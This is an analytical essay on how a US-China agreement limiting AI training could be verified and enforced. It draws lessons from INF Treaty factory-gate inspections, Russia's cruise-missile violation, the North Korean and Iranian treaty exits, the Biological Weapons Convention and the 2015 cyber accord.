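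Governments could also exempt the most sensitive sites from inspection. According to Coe and Vaynman, the 2015 Iran deal allowed extensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. They think critics who wanted everything open were asking for a deal that Iran couldn't safely have accepted. A similar exemption for military data centres would do limited harm to a rule against surpassing today's largest models, because breaking that rule would take hundreds of thousands of chips, but it could wreck a rule that somebody could break with a thousand.

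### Thirty inspectors at a factory gate

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows that enemies can sometimes agree on a level of access both can accept. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the Americans proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Moscow refused. American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar.

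The treaty allowed much less. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, each country could station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants, around the clock, for up to 13 years. The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow, and the Soviets went to Magna, Utah, but neither team could enter the factory.

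American inspectors at Votkinsk had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile, which the Soviets had stopped making there, from the SS-25, which the treaty allowed and the plant still made. Both missiles left the plant in similar canisters and railcars, and their first stages were alike. But the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long, compared with 3.07 metres for the SS-25's. The Americans could weigh and measure the railcars and use an imaging system to see the dimensions of the missile inside. Eight times a year they could also choose a canister and have it opened. These checks were enough to tell the two missiles apart without letting the Americans examine how the Soviets built them.

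Soviet leaders had also changed their view of the risk. Coe and Vaynman cite memoirs and Politburo records suggesting that these leaders came to think their generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence, not to protect military power. Gorbachev could make that judgement partly because he wanted the treaty. Xi would have to make the same kind of judgement about warnings from his own armed forces and security ministries.

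Access could also be disputed after the treaty came into force. In March 1990 the Soviets moved three missiles out of Votkinsk without letting the Americans use the imaging system, saying the two sides hadn't yet agreed that it was ready. The US Secretary of State protested to the Soviet Foreign Minister. According to a Federation of American Scientists page on the dispute, experts from both countries then spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes that met Soviet concerns. The system was running by the end of the month.

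An AI agreement would need something similarly narrow to measure. Designs that send only hashes or short verdicts out of a data centre are meant to provide it. Inspection was easier at Votkinsk because inspectors were looking for a large object that had to leave through a gate, and a missile of the wrong length was clear evidence. A government could train a model and use it for research without ever moving it out of the building. And if the two countries' engineers disagreed about a monitoring device in a data centre, a banned training run might finish during a month of argument.

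### After detection

In January 1961 the strategist Fred Iklé, who later ran the US arms control agency, published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. Governments were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests and arguing about how to detect violations. Iklé thought they had neglected what would happen after a violation was detected. He had argued in a RAND memorandum the year before, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), that the risk of detection would deter a government only if it feared that the consequences would outweigh what it gained.

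Iklé expected those consequences to be disappointing, because people around the world soon forget a violation and the injured country may not want to spoil its other plans for the relationship. He also distinguished two military responses, as Roberts (2001) explains in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. A *restorative* response puts the injured country back where it would have been without the agreement, for example by resuming its own tests. A *punitive* response goes further and leaves the cheat worse off than if it had complied.

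Restoring the balance is a poor deterrent, because a country that cheats gains if it escapes detection and otherwise ends up where it would have been anyway. In the detection model, the loss L is then zero and the threshold rises to 100%, so any chance of getting away with it makes cheating worthwhile. Punishment works better, but Iklé warned that the injured country would have to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

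For AI, lifting the limits on American companies after a Chinese violation would be a restorative response. Cutting off chips that China had received under the agreement would add some punishment, as long as China still needed them. American leaders might hesitate to do either. A president who had staked his reputation on the agreement, or who wanted Chinese help with trade, would have reasons to accept an excuse about a faulty cooling system. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that this is what usually happens, because the US government prioritizes keeping the arms control process alive and so is reluctant to call out violations or act on them seriously.

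### The missile that took eleven years

The later history of the INF Treaty partly supports that complaint. Factory-gate monitoring ended on 31 May 2001, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. American intelligence believes that a few years later Russia secretly began developing a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, that could fly farther than the treaty allowed.

*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a 2018 briefing from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, describes how Russia allegedly hid the violation. The treaty banned ground-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but it let countries test a missile over those distances from a fixed launcher if they meant to put it on a ship or aircraft. Russia tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher at well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile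 launcher at less than 500. Each test looked legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile that could fly the banned distance.

The United States was slow to act on its suspicions. The dates below come mainly from the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2008 | Washington identifies activity that worries it |
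| Late 2011 | Officials begin to tell members of Congress |
| 2013 | Washington raises the matter with Moscow |
| July 2014 | The State Department publicly accuses Russia of a violation |
| December 2016 | Russia apparently deploys the missile |
| December 2017 | Washington announces economic measures and research into a missile of its own |
| August 2019 | The United States leaves the treaty |

Russia always denied the charge and said the missile had flown less than 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it offered to demonstrate this if the Americans would show that their launchers in Romania couldn't fire cruise missiles of the banned range. Washington refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile. Most of the American evidence is still secret.

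Protecting the process only partly explains the delay. The Obama administration thought the treaty still served American interests and hoped to bring Russia back into compliance. Officials also had to be careful about what they revealed. Coats said Russia kept demanding more information to find out how the Americans had detected the missile, and that it acknowledged the missile's existence only after Washington published its name. Someone who learned about a hidden Chinese data centre from an informant would face the same choice between proving the accusation and protecting the source.

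Jim Mattis, later Trump's defence secretary, said in early 2017 that the violation wouldn't give Russia a "significant military advantage", so the long delay was bearable. When the United States left the treaty, it was free to build the same kind of missile, which is close to what Iklé meant by a restorative response. Coats believed that Russia had wanted to keep the Americans constrained while it quietly built its own force, and that seems to have worked for about a decade.

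Roberts also describes the difficulty of getting other countries to help. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration failed to convince many allies that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Many concluded that they couldn't trust Washington to get the evidence right. Roberts adds that allies may find it convenient to dispute evidence when the alternative is joining sanctions. The false intelligence about Iraq, two years after Roberts wrote, probably reduced trust further. If sanctions on China depended on Europe or on the Dutch company that makes chip-printing machines, Washington would need evidence that convinced foreigners.

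### Caught in time, stopped too late

An AI project could be much faster than a missile programme. Suppose a banned project needs four months and inspectors detect it after two. The other government then needs three months to confirm the evidence, agree on what to do, and either restart its own paused development or persuade allies to cut off supplies. Its response would be ready a month after the project was finished.

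| Project detected after | Response takes | Response ready after | In time for a four-month project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months | 4 months | Only just |
| 2 months | 3 months | 5 months | No, one month late |
| 2 months | 1 month | 3 months | Yes |
| 3 months | 1 month | 4 months | Only just |

The chance of detection can therefore be a misleading measure of how well an agreement works. Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting the project each month. Over four months, they have a 94% chance of detecting it. But if responding takes three months, only detection in the first month stops the project, and the chance of that is 50%.

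In the earlier example of a government with no fear of AI, a gain of 90 from cheating and a penalty of 10, inspectors needed a 90% chance of detection to deter cheating. The 94% figure is above that threshold, but the government still cheats if it expects to finish its project whenever inspectors notice it after the first month. In those cases it keeps the gain of 90 and loses only the 10, so cheating is worth about 36 on average.

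Governments could respond faster if they prepared before anything went wrong. Wagman proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs and what follows from them, which would save time they would otherwise spend negotiating. Keeping paused American teams together and drafting sanctions with allies beforehand would also save time. Cutting the response from three months to one would help more here than making the inspectors somewhat better. If inspectors still had a 50% chance of detecting the project each month, the faster response would raise the chance of stopping it in time from 50% to about 88%.

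If the two governments had agreed to act within days, a false alarm could end the agreement before anyone had checked the alarm. Chinese leaders might also suspect that Washington would use a false alarm as a pretext. Votkinsk is more encouraging. The two sides protested, sent experts and fixed the problem within weeks, but both wanted the treaty to continue.

Coe and Vaynman's model gives some reason to think that even a slow response isn't fatal. If monitoring is perfect and reveals no other secrets, a country whose rival breaks an agreement is no worse off than if there had never been one, because it sees the violation at once and responds as it would have without the agreement. This is less reassuring for a mutual halt, because a country that has paused its best laboratories needs time to restart them, and it will have lost that time only because it kept the agreement.

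### Leaving

North Korea and the United States have both shown that a government can simply walk out. The two exits were very different.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, promising not to build nuclear weapons. In the early 1990s, international inspectors found that its account of its nuclear material didn't match their evidence. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the treaty, but suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its main nuclear plants in return for energy aid. Roberts reports that the American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, credited sanctions with helping to change North Korea's mind.

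That agreement collapsed at the end of 2002 after Washington accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced again that it was leaving the treaty. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed it needed to give only one more day because it had given the rest in 1993. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

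The inspectors had done their job by finding the discrepancy. Other governments knew roughly what North Korea was doing and had years to respond, but they found no response that they were willing to carry out and that North Korea feared enough to stop.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited its uranium enrichment and accepted monitoring in exchange for relief from sanctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but in May 2018 Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and restored American sanctions. He objected that some limits would expire and that the deal didn't cover Iran's missiles or its conduct in the Middle East. Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year, then began to exceed them. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, compared with the deal's ceiling of 3.67%.

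A Chinese official could reasonably conclude from the Iran deal that perfect compliance doesn't guarantee that Washington will stay in an agreement. Inspectors could check Iran's compliance, but not whether the next American president would want the deal. Senate ratification would make an agreement harder to leave but wouldn't prevent withdrawal. Trump also left the INF Treaty, which had been ratified, though in that case he could cite a violation.

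Open withdrawal is less dangerous than secret cheating if the leaving country gives proper notice. With a three-month notice period and the four-month project above, a country that obeyed the rules until the notice expired would finish after seven months, and its rival could respond in three. A country that started work immediately, as North Korea in effect did, would remove that advantage, though expelling the inspectors would at least give its rival a clear warning.

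The risk of an agreement also depends on what each country would keep after leaving. Washington could restore sanctions on Iran within months, but Iran couldn't recover the income it had lost in the meantime. If an AI agreement ended, China would still have any chips America had sold it, and Washington would still know anything its inspectors had learned about Chinese data centres. Both governments could reduce the risk by exchanging benefits gradually and preferring ones they could withdraw. For example, China might rent time on American chips instead of buying them. That would protect Washington better than Beijing, which would have to decide whether to trust the Americans not to cut it off.

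### Two promises without inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty without routine inspections that R Street cites, is the standard warning about promises nobody can check. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty but secretly broke it. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat, and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, did not admit the truth until 1992. The Americans and British then set up joint talks with Russia to bring it into full compliance, but Roberts wrote in 2001 that concerns remained.

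The United States largely complied with the convention. But it had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before signing, because President Nixon's advisers thought they had little military use. So the convention required only what the Americans had already decided to do, and it failed to stop the Soviets from pursuing biological weapons.

Governments later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the Bush administration rejected a draft, arguing that inspections would miss determined cheats while exposing the secrets of American drug companies and biodefence laboratories. This is a particularly severe case of Coe and Vaynman's problem, because a small laboratory can do forbidden work with ordinary equipment. In this respect, research on AI algorithms, or forbidden research by permitted AI models, seems closer to biology than to missiles.

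In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through hacking for commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying and provided no inspectors. Washington was reportedly preparing sanctions on Chinese companies before Xi's visit, which gave him an obvious reason to accept the agreement whether or not he feared hacking.

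Americans who studied the results disagreed about whether China complied:

- In October 2015, the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into American technology and drug companies, starting the day after the agreement.
- In June 2016, another company, FireEye, reported that successful Chinese intrusions had fallen sharply. But it dated the start of the fall to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and suggested that Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and earlier American pressure had contributed.
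- In November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed.

Some of these findings are compatible. China may have cut back for a while, then resumed when the trade war gave it less reason to please Washington. It may also have replaced easily detected military hackers with more skilful ones. Investigators who found stolen files couldn't always tell whether the thief wanted to help a company or the army, and only theft to help a company broke the agreement.

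The hacking accord suggests that a threat of sanctions can get a signature and perhaps some restraint, even without inspectors or shared fear. It doesn't show that China keeps its word or that it always breaks it, and the restraint would be hard to rely on once the threat faded or relations worsened. An AI agreement with declared data centres would give both countries much better evidence of compliance than the accord did, but a promise about how governments use AI might lead to the same argument over compliance.

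### Why a good record proves little

Supporters of agreements sometimes point out that governments keep most of the treaties they sign. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that this is broadly true but think it proves little, because governments help write the treaties they sign and often choose terms that require little more than they would have done anyway. High compliance may therefore show only that the treaties were undemanding. Downs and his colleagues call the difference between what a treaty requires and what its members would have done without it the *depth* of cooperation.

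Suppose that out of 100 agreements, 90 require almost nothing and governments keep 99% of them, while the other ten require real sacrifice and governments keep half. Overall compliance would be about 94%. Someone who used that figure to predict whether China would keep a demanding AI agreement would be badly overconfident, because the relevant rate in this example is 50%.

The same problem affects the hawks' evidence. Famous violations, such as the Soviet biological programme, are among the few cases in which a government badly wanted what it had promised to give up. They are poor evidence about whether China would break a promise that required little sacrifice.

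Downs and colleagues were criticising the view that most violations come from confusion or lack of capacity, and that help and discussion work better than punishment. They found that enforcement mattered when governments had a real temptation to cheat. The INF Treaty fits that finding. It worked well while both governments wanted it and American inspectors were stationed at the factory gate, but badly once Russia wanted a missile the treaty prohibited and saw no penalty worth fearing.

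The first AI agreements between the United States and China will probably be shallow. Both governments would gain from quickly explaining an accidental cyberattack, and neither would lose much by describing how it tests models. If China kept such promises for five years, American negotiators would learn that the communication channel worked and that Chinese officials responded when contacted. They would learn much less about whether China would halt a training run that it thought could win it the AI race.

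They would learn more from a modest agreement that required a real sacrifice. The two governments might each agree to hold back one leading model for a month while the other's experts watched a set of safety tests. A month's delay wouldn't decide the race, so neither would risk much. But each would have to disappoint a powerful company, let foreigners near something valuable, and decide how to respond if the other ended its delay a week early.
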